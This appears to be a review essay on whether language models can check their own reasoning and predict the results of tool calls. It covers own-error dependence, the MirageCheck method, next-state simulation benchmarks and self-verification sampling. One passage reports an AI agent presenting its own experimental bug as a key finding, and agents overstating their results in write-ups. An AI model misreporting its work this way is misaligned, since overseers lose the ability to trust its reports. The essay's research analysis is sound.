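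Gemini 2.5 Pro also showed signs of bias towards its own output, accepting 92.9% of its own correct steps but as few as 85.1% of GPT-5's. It was worse at catching its own errors than those of the other two models. This may reflect own-error dependence, but Gemini's errors may also have been harder for other models to spot, since GPT-5 missed more of them than of its own or Claude's.

### Separating own-error dependence from leniency

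A model may accept many of its own wrong answers because it accepts nearly every answer, or because any judge would miss its mistakes. A test of whether it is especially likely to accept its own errors has to account for both possibilities.

Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Verification Mirage*, did this with six small open models that answer questions about medical images. They collected wrong answers from all six and had every model judge all of them, with the same prompt, in a fresh context and without the name of the model that wrote the answer. In simplified form, their statistical model is

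log-odds of acceptance = leniency of the judge + persuasiveness of the author's errors + own-error effect

where the last term applies only when the judge and the author are the same model. Six judges and six authors make 36 pairs, and 30 of those pairs consist of two different models. These 30 show how lenient each judge is and how persuasive each author's errors are. If the six remaining pairs have more acceptances than those two factors predict, the excess is own-error dependence.

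For all six models, the odds of accepting a wrong answer were between 2.32 and 8.53 times as high when the model had written the answer itself. These are ratios of odds, so the difference in percentages is smaller. If a model accepts 60% of other models' wrong answers, it would accept 78% of its own comparable wrong answers at a ratio of 2.32, and 93% at a ratio of 8.53.

The models were also very lenient, accepting an average of 71.0% of their own wrong answers. Their other scores imply that they accepted a little over 80% of the right ones, so acceptance multiplied the odds that an answer was right by only about 1.15. An answer with a 50% chance of being right would have a 53% or 54% chance after passing the check.

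The model may just be agreeing with the answer it is shown. To avoid this, one could hide the answer, have the model solve the problem again and compare the two results. Jin and colleagues tried this on answers they knew to be wrong, and 79.0% of the time the new answer repeated the original error or was compatible with it. Solving again was a worse check than asking the model whether the answer was right, and it accepted between 83% and 95% of wrong answers, depending on the dataset. Two matching answers from the same model are therefore weak evidence when both come from the same misreading of an image.

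The models did use the image to some extent. When Jin and colleagues replaced each image with a similar one, about a third of the acceptances disappeared. But the models kept 66.4% of their wrong acceptances and 70.4% of their right ones, so seeing the correct image had done little to help them tell the two apart.

Errors that pass a check like this tend to persist. Jin and colleagues fed the verdicts back to the models for five rounds of revision. At the end, 67% to 96% of the initially wrong answers, depending on the dataset, were still wrong and passed the model's check. Only 1.5% to 5.9% had been corrected.

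### Forcing a test that the answer could fail

Jin and colleagues' repair, called MirageCheck, replaces the general question "is this right?" with a narrow question about the image. Suppose a model has said that an X-ray shows fluid around the left lung, and has accepted that answer on review. The procedure then has three stages:

- **Contrast.** The model answers the original question again without seeing its first answer, and this time says the right lung. It turns the disagreement into a neutral question, such as which lung has a white area at its base.
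- **Measure.** In a fresh context, the model sees only the image and the neutral question, and writes down what it observes.
- **Bind.** The model gets the written observation and the two competing answers in random order, and decides which answer the observation supports.

The first answer is kept only if the observation supports it. The model that makes the observation isn't told which answer it is testing, so it can't simply agree with that answer. The second answer is used only to show what to look for and doesn't count as a vote.

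MirageCheck accepted 39.5% of wrong answers, compared with 58.9% for the best of the other methods that Jin and colleagues tried. It did this partly by being stricter. The published averages imply that it also rejected nearly four in ten right answers, about twice as many as the ordinary check. Its acceptance was still better evidence that an answer was right, multiplying the odds by about 1.6, compared with 1.15 for the ordinary check. On a set of expert-level questions, however, it rejected more right and wrong answers than the ordinary check and was no better at telling them apart.

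In the five-round loop, average accuracy fell from 41.2% to 38.6% with the ordinary check and ended at 41.3% with MirageCheck. MirageCheck prevented the damage from bad feedback but barely improved the answers. Since the same model carries out all three stages, MirageCheck can't help if the model misreads the image in the same way when asked a narrow question.

### Have newer models outgrown the problem?

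Most of the worst results come from GPT-4 and from image models with a few billion parameters. Developers have since used reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards to train models to reason at length before answering. In this method, the model tries many problems and software rewards the answers that match a known solution. Models trained this way often stop in the middle of a solution to check their work, so the early failures may be weak evidence about them.

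Hard2Verify provides some evidence that models check steps better when they reason at length first. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of correct steps accepted and the share of wrong steps rejected, so a coin toss scores 50%. GPT-4.1, which does not reason at length first, scored 56.2%. OpenAI's reasoning model o3, from the same year, scored 78.7%, and GPT-5 scored 86.5%. A related score rose from 61.5 to 74.6 when Pandit and colleagues raised the reasoning effort of a single open model, gpt-oss-120B, from low to high. Taking a majority vote among as many as 16 quick judgments by a smaller model made almost no difference, much as Iyengar found for MATH-500.

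Better checking might come from the general training or might need training of its own. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, compared the two directly. They trained three small models on the same mathematics problems in two ways. One version earned rewards for solving a problem. The other earned rewards only for saying correctly whether one of its own solutions was right, and it practised on equal numbers of right and wrong solutions. Afterwards, Chen and colleagues had both versions judge solutions written by a different model:

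| Model size | Correct verdicts before training | After training to solve | After training to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 45.6% | 46.0% | 62.3% |
| 3 billion | 59.8% | 55.2% | 65.7% |
| 7 billion | 64.5% | 68.8% | 69.5% |

Chen and colleagues conclude that learning to solve problems does not teach a model to check solutions. Their results for the two smaller models support this, but the largest model's checking improved almost as much from learning to solve as from learning to check. Three sizes are too few to establish a trend, and the largest model, at 7 billion parameters, is far smaller than leading models. If the pattern continued, large reasoning models could gain much of their checking ability from ordinary training, as defenders of self-checking would expect.

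Training the models to check also made them better at solving problems. The 7-billion-parameter model trained only to check solved 38.4% of test problems, compared with 38.9% for the one trained to solve, and generated about a quarter as much text. It seems to have done less reviewing that changed nothing.

The trained check was less useful for choosing between answers. For the smallest model, Chen and colleagues combined its verdicts with a majority vote over its answers. This raised accuracy from 55.2% to 56.4% on MATH-500 and from 25.8% to 27.2% on a set of olympiad problems, and made no difference on a third set. Before training, adding the model's verdicts had lowered accuracy on that third set by 3.6 points.

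Chen and colleagues left out of training every problem on which all the model's sampled answers were wrong, because such problems are usually too hard to learn from. This matters for own-error dependence because a model that is wrong every time may well hold a consistent false belief, which is when it most needs to doubt itself. In their test of error correction, the trained models were better at recovering from mistakes in a half-finished solution, but GPT-4.1 had planted those mistakes, so the test didn't measure how well the models correct their own.

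Other researchers train solving and checking together. *FABSVer* (Shao and colleagues, 2026) starts from human judgments of solutions. It trains one checker for the solutions and a second for the first checker's verdicts, then uses reinforcement learning to teach a single model both to solve problems and to verify its own work. The second checker addresses a weakness of simple rewards, which can reward a model for giving the right verdict for a bad reason. *FABSVer* also notes that models trained with verifiable rewards are often overconfident about their own answers, which suggests that ordinary training alone does not remove the problem.

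The newest evidence concerns work that has no exact checker. Epoch AI, a research group, gives models tasks from its own staff's work and has people grade the results. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of six models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. This result does not by itself show that the models check their work poorly, since a model may recognise a flaw it cannot fix.

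*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a clearer example of failed self-checking from an earlier round of Epoch's tests. GPT-6 Astra was running an experiment on other models and set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It misread these failures in its own results and presented them as a key finding about the models. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports a separate test of whether AI agents can invent new training methods. The best attempt achieved 15% of the gain from a method that human researchers had developed, and the agents' write-ups overstated what they had achieved.

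The general claim that language models cannot check their own reasoning is therefore out of date. GPT-5 judged olympiad proofs well enough for its verdicts to be useful. But no one has shown that training removes a model's tendency to accept its own mistakes.

### From answers to actions

The puzzles test whether a model can apply rules it has been given. The prompt states all the rules, so when GPT-4 rejected a valid plan in Mystery Blocksworld, it had all the information it needed. An airline's booking system has rules that the agent may never have seen, so a model could check every puzzle correctly and still mispredict what a tool call will do. Success on the puzzles is therefore only weak evidence that a model can simulate actions well, though failure suggests that it will do so poorly.

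Most of the gain from the exact checkers also came from discarding up to 14 wrong attempts without penalty. An agent seldom has a perfect checker available before it acts, so it may not get the same gain.

Checking a proof is less like checking an action, because everything that makes a step valid is on the page or in general mathematical knowledge, and nothing changes while the model is reading. Proofs are still useful for studying long chains of steps, where one unnoticed mistake undermines everything after it. The same is true of a chain of predicted actions, but its errors can also come from wrong guesses about the environment, which the model can't detect by rereading the chain.

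The medical images are relevant to agents that work from screenshots, because such an agent has to read the current state from an image before it can predict anything. If it misreads the fare class on a booking page, the same model may well repeat the mistake when it checks. The 71.0% figure should not be applied to these agents, though, because Jin and colleagues tested small models and found false acceptance rates 22 to 34 points lower on everyday images than on medical ones.

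Their experimental design would carry over better. Researchers could collect wrong tool calls from several agents, run each call in a copy of the environment to find its actual outcome, and have every model predict the outcome of every call. That would show whether a model mispredicts the outcomes of its own bad calls more often than those of other models' equally bad calls. If so, a different model would make a better checker, even if it were no more accurate overall.

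## How accurately language models predict an environment's next state

In many experiments, researchers give a language model a state and an action, ask it for the next state, and compare the prediction with what the environment actually did. Accuracy ranges from under 5% to over 99%, depending on the environment, how much of its state the model can see, and how the researchers score the prediction.

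### Ways of scoring a prediction

Exact match, the strictest score, counts a prediction as right only if it is identical to the real next state. This is too strict when one state can be described in several ways, and it penalizes a wrong timestamp as heavily as a booking for the wrong customer.

Another method scores only the change. The model lists what the action will add, alter or delete, a program applies that list to the old state, and the result must equal the real new state. According to the survey by Li and colleagues, predicting whole states suits compact environments such as text games, while predicting changes suits web pages, where the page can be very long but a click usually alters only a few elements.

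A list of changes also allows partial credit. Suppose cancelling a reservation makes three changes, and a model predicts two of them plus one that never happens. Two changes are on both lists and four are on at least one, so the overlap, called intersection over union, is 2/4, or 50%. For free text such as search results, researchers often have another model rate the prediction against the real result.

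All these scores cover single steps. For whole rollouts, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *From Word to World*, use a consistency ratio. An agent works through a task inside the simulator, and the researchers then replay its actions in the real environment:

consistency ratio = success rate of the replayed actions / success rate of the agent working directly in the real environment

A ratio of 1 means that plans made in the simulator work as often as plans made with real feedback. The ratio does not measure the share of simulated successes that also succeed in the real environment. In one test on text-adventure games, the small OpenAI model GPT-4o-mini succeeded in 100% of its simulated attempts, but only 69% of them succeeded when replayed in the real games. It solved 97% of the games when it played them directly, so the ratio was 0.71. A check that approved every plan that succeeded in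 this simulator would have accepted the 31% that failed on replay, so its false acceptance rate would have been 100%.

### From GPT-4 to specialised simulators

*Can Language Models Serve as Text-Based World Simulators?* (Wang, Todd et al., 2024) tested how well GPT-4 predicts the next state in 31 small text games about everyday science and common sense, such as filling a cup from a tap. The prompt contained the full current state and, in most versions, the rules. GPT-4's best score on actions that changed something was 59.9%. Four of the researchers tried the same task on a sample from five of GPT-4's worst games. The sample was chosen so that GPT-4 would be right about half the time. The researchers averaged 80%, and GPT-4 scored 49%.

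GPT-4 was much better at judging a state than at predicting one. Given the true next state and the rules, it was correct in 92.1% of cases about the player's score and whether the game was over.

Li and colleagues showed in 2025 how much training on a particular environment can add. They recorded GPT-4o at work in four text environments, 40,000 to 70,000 attempts in each, and took 160,000 examples of tool calls from a public dataset. They then trained small open models to predict the environment's next response. Exact-match accuracy was as follows:

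| Environment | Claude Sonnet 4.5, no examples | Claude Sonnet 4.5, three examples | Trained model, 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household tasks) | 64.7% | 77.0% | 99.9% |
| SciWorld (science experiments) | 56.8% | 73.1% | 98.6% |
| TextWorld (text adventures) | 17.7% | 49.1% | 70.6% |
| WebShop (a simulated shopping site) | 58.8% | 56.7% | 79.1% |
| StableToolBench (tool calls) | 0% | 0% | 48.9% |

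Some of the improvement comes from learning the wording of each environment's replies. GPT-5's accuracy on ALFWorld rose from 35% to 67% after it saw three examples, which are too few to teach it much about kitchens. Exact match also understates the trained model's accuracy on tool calls, where its predictions had a 79% word-by-word overlap with the real replies.

The scores near 99% also depended on favourable conditions. ALFWorld and SciWorld follow fixed rules, and their simulators started with a full description of the environment, which can include things the agent cannot see, such as the contents of a closed drawer. The TextWorld simulator had no full description. More data would probably not close every gap. Accuracy in the three rule-based worlds stopped improving at about 20,000 recorded attempts, while accuracy on tool calls was still rising at 160,000.

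### Tool calls that change a database

An agent that books flights or edits records needs a simulator for the kind of environment where the trained models did worst. *EnvSimBench* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, 2026) tested seven large models on 400 tool calls in 167 small software systems, such as one that manages investment funds. The models included GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6, all of which now have successors. Each model received the full current state and the tool's code, so in principle it could work out nearly everything the call would do.

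On the 100 calls that changed nothing, the models predicted the resulting state correctly 99% to 100% of the time. On the 300 calls that changed something, they were correct only 10% to 23% of the time. Letting them reason at length before predicting raised that range to between 19% and 25%.

Liu and colleagues then built a larger set with 100 calls for each number of changes. These are the best scores that any of the seven models achieved:

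| Changes the call makes | New state right | Tool's reply right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 69% |
| 1 | 81% | 95% |
| 2 | 39% | 93% |
| 3 | 30% | 100% |
| 5 | 6% | 87% |
| 7 | 24% | 89% |
| 12 | 10% | 56% |

When a call changed the state, the models usually predicted the reply far more accurately than the new state. On calls in the original set that made five changes, GLM-5, a Chinese open model, predicted the reply correctly 90% of the time and the new state 2% of the time. Checking only the predicted reply would have missed most of the errors in the predicted state.

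The difficulty of predicting a call's effects depends on whether the changes follow a pattern, as well as on how many there are. When one call blocked ten consecutive dates in a calendar, all six models that Liu and colleagues compared predicted the result correctly, because the ten changes followed one pattern. Confirming a login code makes only five changes, but each needs its own reasoning, and all seven models failed to predict them correctly.

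Among calls with three or more changes, only 23% to 28% of each model's failures were unavoidable because they involved a value that exists only when the program runs, such as the exact time. Still, an agent deciding whether to mark a task as complete doesn't need to know the exact second the system will record it, so exact match understates how useful these simulations could be for checking an action.

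Models did better in a wider test. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), from the team behind Alibaba's Qwen models, tests 2,170 predictions across seven kinds of environment, from terminals to phone apps. GPT-5.2 compared each prediction with the real result and rated its format, factual accuracy, consistency, realism and completeness. A Qwen model trained specially for simulation had the best average, 58.7 out of 100, followed by GPT-5.4 with 58.3. These scores are quality ratings, not the percentage of predictions that were right. Web search was the hardest environment, with a best score of 37.8, because its results depend on pages that change constantly. The order of the models is more dependable than their scores, since three different judges ranked them almost identically but differed in strictness.

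The Qwen team also measured how accurately a model predicted the results of commands in its own reasoning while working on terminal tasks. Its predictions matched the real outcome 69.9% of the time before training on next-state prediction and 78.3% after. The team compared meaning rather than exact wording, so these figures aren't comparable to Liu and colleagues' 10% to 23%. The figures also cover only the steps where the model made a prediction.

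In one of these tasks, the model had to set up a mailing list, but the mail server kept rejecting a valid address. Before the training, the model predicted that new routing settings would fix this, and it tried variations until it ran out of time. After the training, it correctly predicted that the server checks whether a recipient exists before checking the routing, and it fixed the list of recipients instead.

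### How errors add up over a rollout

Even a good simulator becomes unreliable if the chain of predictions is long enough. If each prediction is right with probability q, independently of the others, the chance that a rollout of k steps contains no error is

qᵏ

| Accuracy per step | 5 steps | 10 steps | 20 steps | 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 99% | 98% | 95% |
| 99% | 95% | 90% | 82% | 61% |
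| 95% | 77% | 60% | 36% | 8% |
| 80% | 33% | 11% | 1% | under 0.01% |

At GPT-4's 59.9%, as Wang and colleagues point out, fewer than 1% of ten-step rollouts would be free of errors.

Real errors often do less damage than the formula implies, partly because they cluster instead of occurring independently. A simulator that gets one of an airline's rules wrong makes errors whenever that rule comes up and may make none otherwise. Suppose that 90% of tasks never involve that rule and are simulated without error, while each step in the other 10% has a 90% chance of being right. Average accuracy is 99% per step, but about 90% of 50-step rollouts contain no errors, compared with 61% if errors were independent.

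Many errors also make no difference to the plan. The trained model was 70.6% accurate on TextWorld, so by the formula only 3% of ten-step rollouts would be free of errors. Yet the average consistency ratio on TextWorld was 0.92, close to the 0.96 for ALFWorld and 0.91 for SciWorld. Some of the errors counted there were correct states worded differently, and others presumably concerned objects that the plan never used. The ratio was lower on WebShop, at 0.67.

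Errors compound faster when later steps are harder than the steps used to calculate average accuracy. The Qwen team tested whether predictions took account of earlier events, such as the agent writing a file several turns before. In terminal sessions, the best model passed only 56.1% of these tests. Errors also compound faster than the average implies when it includes many actions that change nothing. If a simulator is always right about those actions and 90% right about the rest, and the two kinds are equally common, its average is 95%. It would then predict every step of a plan made of 20 changes correctly 12% of the time, compared with 36% if it were 95% accurate on both kinds of action.

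The formula counts a rollout as wrong from its first error onwards, so it doesn't measure how much worse the predictions get after that. Most single-step tests give the simulator the true history each time, but in a rollout it has to continue from its own predictions, and one wrong state can lead to others unlike anything in its training. Liu and colleagues' test supplies the correct state before every call, so even its low scores are a best case for longer plans.

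### What simulators get wrong

Some errors occur because the simulator lacks facts about the environment. On WebShop, for example, it has to guess which products a search will return. With GPT-4o as the agent, the consistency ratio was 0.56, but it rose to nearly 1 when Li and colleagues started the rollout with real search results. Since the simulator was unchanged, most of the loss had come from the missing results rather than from errors in modeling how the shop works.

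Business software adds hidden rules to the hidden facts. Gupta, Li and colleagues (2026), in *World of Workflows*, built a test on ServiceNow, a platform that companies use to manage staff requests, equipment and other records. Their version contains more than 4,000 business rules and 55 workflows, which are automatic sequences of steps that start when a record changes. In one example, an agent has to assign two pieces of equipment to an employee whose security clearance is high enough for both. The agent assigns the first, and this happens:

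1. The employee now has more than three items, so one workflow lowers the employee's clearance by a level.
2. The lower clearance triggers a second workflow, which looks for equipment that the employee may no longer hold.
3. That workflow takes the equipment away.

One action in a database can trigger a cascade of further changes through rules the agent can't see. The agent normally sees only messages that its own calls succeeded. Gupta and colleagues found that leading models consistently failed to predict these cascades. When the researchers showed agents a log of every database change after each action, the success rate rose as much as sevenfold. The log doesn't reveal the rules, and an agent gets it only after acting, so it helps with the next decision but cannot prevent the first mistake.

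An agent can also learn hidden rules by experiment. In *Continual Enterprise World Model Discovery in Dynamic Systems* (Mishra, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026), agents changed records in a small ServiceNow system with 25 rules, watched what else changed, and wrote down the rules they inferred. One such rule might be that rejecting an approval sets its sequence number to 99. The agents could also read the rule definitions while they experimented. When three models used these notes to predict the side effects of new actions, their predictions overlapped with the actual changes by 76% to 90% on average, compared with 69% to 83% for agents that looked up the rules for each question. The agents with notes did better mainly because they predicted fewer changes that never happened.

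Running the notes as a program did worse than either method, with an overlap of 59% to 63%. The notation could not express some of the rules, such as those that fire when a record is created. A language model reading the same notes could apparently fill in missing rules at least some of the time, which a program can't do.

Mishra and colleagues then altered the system without telling the agents. All three models noticed when one rule changed and when a new one appeared. The system also stopped recalculating an item's total price from its quantity and unit cost, but none of the models dropped that rule. An agent with that rule in its notes would keep predicting the recalculation. This resembles Davidson and colleagues' finding that models still accept an outdated fact after learning its replacement.

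Arithmetic was another weakness in the 2024 test. GPT-4 handled simple on-off properties well, but its errors clustered around values such as temperature and elapsed time. On the sampled moves from a game about the temperature of bath water, it was right 60% of the time, while the human testers were right 99% of the time. Newer models can often avoid such errors by writing out the calculation. In one of the Qwen team's examples, their model predicted the output of a command that counts the bytes in a file. It counted the characters one by one, including the invisible line breaks, and got the correct total of 53.

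Changes that the agent does not cause directly are even harder to predict. When an agent turns on a tap, for example, the cup in the sink then fills by itself. GPT-4 correctly predicted at most 77.1% of the direct changes and at most 49.7% of those caused by the environment. When it had to predict both kinds at once, it tended to focus on the direct changes and omit the others. Clock time is an extreme case. In the login example, one model identified all five changes but still failed because the time it predicted was off by 34 seconds. Other people's actions can be just as unpredictable.

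Models sometimes invent reasons for an action to fail. In Liu and colleagues' test, one tool call submitted three valid wildlife sightings, and four of the six models examined predicted that the system would reject them. Three of those models called ordinary latitudes such as 38.75 invalid. The fourth said the sightings were duplicates made within a minute of each other, although they were more than eleven days apart. Nothing in the tool's code supported either objection. In another case, DeepSeek-V3.2 predicted an error because a task was "already completed", although its prompt listed the task as in progress. A check based on these simulations would reject good actions for reasons that sound sensible.

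### Why average accuracy can mislead

A check has to recognise the candidates that would fail, and these may be a small part of the data behind an average. Imagine two simulators, each tested on 90 actions that work and 10 that don't:

| | Predicts success for the 90 good actions | Predicts success for the 10 bad actions | Accuracy | t/f |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator A | 90 | 5 | 95% | 2 |
| Simulator B | 81 | 1 | 90% | 9 |

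Simulator B is less accurate than Simulator A but is a much better filter. On a harder task where half the candidate actions are bad, 90% of the actions Simulator B accepts would be right, compared with 67% for Simulator A.

The failed calls in Liu and colleagues' test changed nothing, so a simulator that always predicted "no change" would be right about all of them. The models' perfect scores on those calls are therefore weak evidence that they can recognise a failure. Training can widen the gap in accuracy between actions that change nothing and actions that change something. *RLVR-World* (2025) used reinforcement learning to improve a small simulator on the text games that Wang and colleagues had used. Accuracy was 34.7 points higher than with ordinary fine-tuning on actions that changed nothing, but only 8.9 points higher on those that changed something.

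Liu and colleagues trained one small model only on calls that changed the state. It predicted the new state correctly in 47.5% of cases, more than any of the seven large models. But it got no replies right for calls that failed or changed nothing, and it tended to predict success where the real tool would have returned an error. Adding failed and no-change calls to the training data raised its score on those replies to 73–78%, but lowered its overall accuracy on the state by two to four points.

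Training data can also lack the kinds of mistakes a weaker agent makes. Li and colleagues kept GPT-4o's failed attempts as well as its successes, but on SciWorld, a simulator trained only on those attempts had a consistency ratio of 0.49 when GPT-4o-mini used it. With the same amount of data from four different agents, none of them GPT-4o-mini, the ratio rose to 0.81. Claude Sonnet 4.5's ratio, however, fell from 0.87 to 0.75 with the mixed data. Still, the actions that are most important for a check to catch are probably closer to a weak agent's mistakes than to a strong agent's usual choices.

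The most useful figure for a filter is therefore the model's accuracy on actions that really fail. The Qwen team tested whether models predict an appropriate error when a command or tool call cannot work. GPT-5.4 did so in 88.7% of the terminal cases but only 65.4% of the software engineering cases. A filter that relied on its simulations could let through up to about a third of the failing software engineering actions. The tests don't measure false alarms, so they give a limit for f but no value for t.

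Li and colleagues also used their WebShop simulator to check purchases, which end the task and cannot be undone. The agent simulated the purchase first and bought the product only if the simulator predicted success. Otherwise it kept shopping. With up to two such checks, all seven agents did better. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved from 61% to 62%, and GPT-4 Turbo from 17.7% to 33.3%. So a simulator that is wrong about one step in five can still be useful, although some of the gain may come from the extra shopping that follows a rejection.

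Allowing up to 50 checks reduced GPT-4 Turbo's success rate to 25.6% and left GPT-5 at 51.5%, barely above the 51.0% it achieved without checks. In the simple theory of repeated sampling, extra attempts should never reduce the number of successes. Li and colleagues' explanation is that each check adds to the text the agent is working from and changes how it behaves, taking it further from the situations the simulator learned to predict.

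## Training a model to predict the results of its own tool calls

The simulator that vetted purchases on WebShop was a separate model, but developers can instead train the agent's own model to predict what its tool calls will do. The model might then use its predictions to choose between candidate actions. The training might also help it propose better actions, because learning how an environment responds teaches it something about acting there. *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next* (2026) draws a similar distinction between methods that use prediction only in training and those that use it to choose actions. Guo and colleagues' method, dynamics modelling (DyMo), uses prediction for both purposes.

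### Two training sets and an extra loss

Guo and colleagues started from Command R7B, a small model made by Cohere. They tested it on the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a benchmark that gives a model a request and a list of tools. The model has to write the correct call, or make no call if no tool fits.

They began by fine-tuning the model on two sets of examples:

- **Function calls.** Each example pairs a request with a correct call. For a question about humidity in Miami over the next seven days, the answer is a call to a forecast tool with the right city and number of days.
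- **State predictions.** Each example contains a request, a call and the result of that call. These come from logs of earlier runs of the benchmark and include failures. In one of them the call asks for a forecast of −7 days, and the result is an error message saying that the number must be positive.

Next came reinforcement learning. For each request x, the model writes two calls, y₁ and y₂. The benchmark checks both and returns a result (z₁ and z₂) and a reward of 1 or 0 (r₁ and r₂) for each. Leaving out a small term that keeps the model close to its starting point, training minimizes the sum of two losses:

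call loss = −(r₁ − r₂) log π(y₁ | x) − (r₂ − r₁) log π(y₂ | x)

prediction loss = −log π(z₁ | x, y₁) − log π(z₂ | x, y₂)

where π is the probability that the model assigns to a piece of text. The call loss makes the successful call more likely and the failed one less likely. If both succeed or both fail, the rewards cancel and the model learns almost nothing from them. The prediction loss still applies in those cases, so every call teaches the model something about the checker.

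When the trained model gets a new request, it uses a procedure called self-verification sampling. It writes k candidate calls, works out for each one the probability that the result would be a pass, and carries out the call with the highest probability:

chosen call = the yⱼ with the largest π(pass | x, yⱼ)

The real tools receive only that one call.

### A verdict more than a simulation

Each result in the training data starts with a marker for pass or error, depending on the benchmark's verdict. The selection rule uses only the probability of the pass marker, so Guo and colleagues stop the prediction at that marker. The predicted "state" therefore doesn't include the contents of the result, such as Miami's humidity. This is closer to self-verification, trained on an exact checker's past verdicts, than to internal simulation.

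The tasks are also simpler than the ones that motivate the method. Guo and colleagues write about payments and flight bookings, but each test is one request and one reply, and no call affects the result of a later one. The overall score covers 683 requests. For 457 of them, the checker compares the call with a set of accepted answers. Another 206 offer no suitable tool, and 20 test whether the model makes a call when a suitable tool exists. The overall score excludes the category in which the benchmark runs the calls.

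After fine-tuning, the model correctly predicted whether a call would pass or return an error 93.6% of the time, while only 72.8% of its own calls succeeded. Guo and colleagues take this as a sign that the model judges calls better than it writes them. The comparison is less reliable than it looks, because their breakdown implies that 71% of the calls in the prediction test failed, compared with 27% of the model's own calls. Either the test used quite different calls or the table has its labels reversed. As labeled, the table implies that the model predicted a pass for 88% of the calls that succeeded (t) and only 4% of those that failed (f). With the labels reversed, t would be 96% and f 12%.

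A second worry is that the logs come from the same benchmark as the test requests. Guo and colleagues set aside a fifth of the requests for testing after reinforcement learning, but they don't describe removing those requests from the logs. If the requests stayed in, the model may have been trained on correct answers to them, marked as passes. Both its calls and its verdicts would then look better than they would on new requests.

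### Choosing among 64 candidates

These are the success rates of the fully trained model:

| Method | All 683 requests | Average of the three categories | Call must match (457) | No suitable tool (206) | Suitable tool exists (20) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely answer, no check | 86.7% | 83.6% | 85.6% | 90.3% | 75.0% |
| One random sample | 84.3% | 85.8% | 83.5% | 85.7% | 88.2% |
| Best of 4 samples | 87.7% | 88.9% | 87.6% | 87.4% | 91.8% |
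| Best of 64 samples | 88.4% | 90.7% | 87.8% | 89.3% | 95.0% |

Going from one sample to 64 raises success across all requests by 4.2 points, and four samples are enough to gain 3.4 of those points. But one random sample is a weak baseline. Greedy decoding, in which the model takes the most likely token at every step, gets 86.7% right without any check. Choosing the best of 64 samples improves on that by 1.75 points, or about 12 requests out of 683.

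Averaging the three categories equally makes the gain over greedy decoding look four times as large, at 7.1 points. The smallest category, where success rose from 15 requests out of 20 to 19, contributes 6.7 of those points. Most of that rise isn't due to the check, because a single random sample, with no selection, already scores 88.2% in this category.

At least one candidate was right for over 93% of requests, so an oracle that always picked a right candidate when there was one would have scored about nine points higher than one random sample. Choosing by the model's own verdicts gained roughly half of that.

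### Getting the same request right every time

The check looks much better on pass^k, the chance that all k trials succeed. Guo and colleagues gave the checked version a fixed budget of 64 candidates per request, divided equally among the trials. With one trial, the model chooses from all 64. With 32 trials, it has only two candidates in each and must end up with a correct call every time.

| Trials that must all succeed | Candidates per trial with the check | Success with the check | Success without it (one candidate per trial) |
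|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64 | 89.0% | 87.7% |
| 2 | 32 | 88.0% | 82.4% |
| 4 | 16 | 87.2% | 79.1% |
| 8 | 8 | 86.1% | 75.6% |
| 16 | 4 | 84.1% | 71.6% |
| 32 | 2 | 78.1% | 67.1% |

Further down the table, the task gets harder and the check gets weaker. The drop from 89.0% to 78.1% therefore overstates how much consistency the method would lose over 32 trials if each trial had plenty of candidates, though testing this would take 2,048 candidates per request.

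The column without the check also shows which requests selection can help with. If every request had the same 87.7% chance of success, the model would succeed 32 times in a row on only 1.5% of them. It actually did so on 67.1%, so it is almost always right on about two thirds of requests. It never found a correct call on up to 7%. On the remaining requests, roughly a quarter of the total, it is sometimes right and sometimes wrong, and choosing between two candidates was enough to make it reliable on a good part of them.

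Greedy decoding would probably do better. It gives the same answer to the same request, so its pass^32 should be about equal to its ordinary success rate of 86.7%. That is higher than the checked version's 78.1% at 32 trials, and greedy decoding takes a fraction of the computation. The advantage would shrink with real customers, who word the same request in different ways, and Guo and colleagues didn't test that.

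### Letting the model refuse

In the version that allows refusal, the model makes a call only if it gives at least one candidate more than a 92% chance of passing. Guo and colleagues tried a range of thresholds and chose 92% as a good compromise between precision and refusals.

Precision was about 94.5% whatever the number of candidates. Refusals fell from 23.8% of requests with one candidate to 13.3% with 64.

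Those figures imply that roughly half of the refused calls would have worked. For 100 requests with one candidate each, the model refuses 23.8 and makes 76.2 calls, of which 94.5%, or 72.0, are right. Without the check, 84.3 calls would have been right, so about 12 of the 23.8 refused calls must have been correct.

The estimate depends on the success rate without a check, which the paper gives as 84.3% in one table and 87.7% in another. With the higher value, about two thirds of the refused calls (nearly 16 of 23.8) were correct.

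The same arithmetic gives t and f for the model's verdicts on its own calls. At the lower success rate, t is about 85% and f about 27%, so acceptance multiplies the odds that a call is right by 3.2. At the higher success rate, t is 82% and f is 34%, and acceptance multiplies the odds by 2.4. The prediction test after fine-tuning implied a factor of 22, or 8 with the labels reversed. The model and the threshold changed between that test and these verdicts, but a stricter threshold should have raised the factor. The most likely reason it fell is that the trained model's remaining mistakes are harder for it to recognize.

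For every 100 requests, allowing refusal changes the results as follows:

| Method | Right calls | Wrong calls | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| One candidate, no check | 84.3 | 15.7 | 0 |
| One candidate, refusal allowed | 72.0 | 4.2 | 23.8 |
| Best of 64, no refusals | 88.4 | 11.6 | 0 |
| Best of 64, refusal allowed | 81.9 | 4.8 | 13.3 |

With one candidate, the check prevents 11.5 wrong calls and loses 12.3 right ones, so it is worthwhile if a wrong call does slightly more harm than a right call does good. At the higher success rate, the harm would have to be almost twice the good. A wrong payment would easily do enough harm in either case. With 64 candidates, allowing refusal prevents 6.8 wrong calls and loses 6.5 right ones, a somewhat better ratio.

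Generating more candidates reduces refusals much less than it would if each new candidate had the same 76% chance of passing the threshold. In that case, only 6% of requests would end in refusal with two candidates, and almost none with 64. The observed rate of 13.3% means that the model repeatedly rejects all its candidates for some requests.

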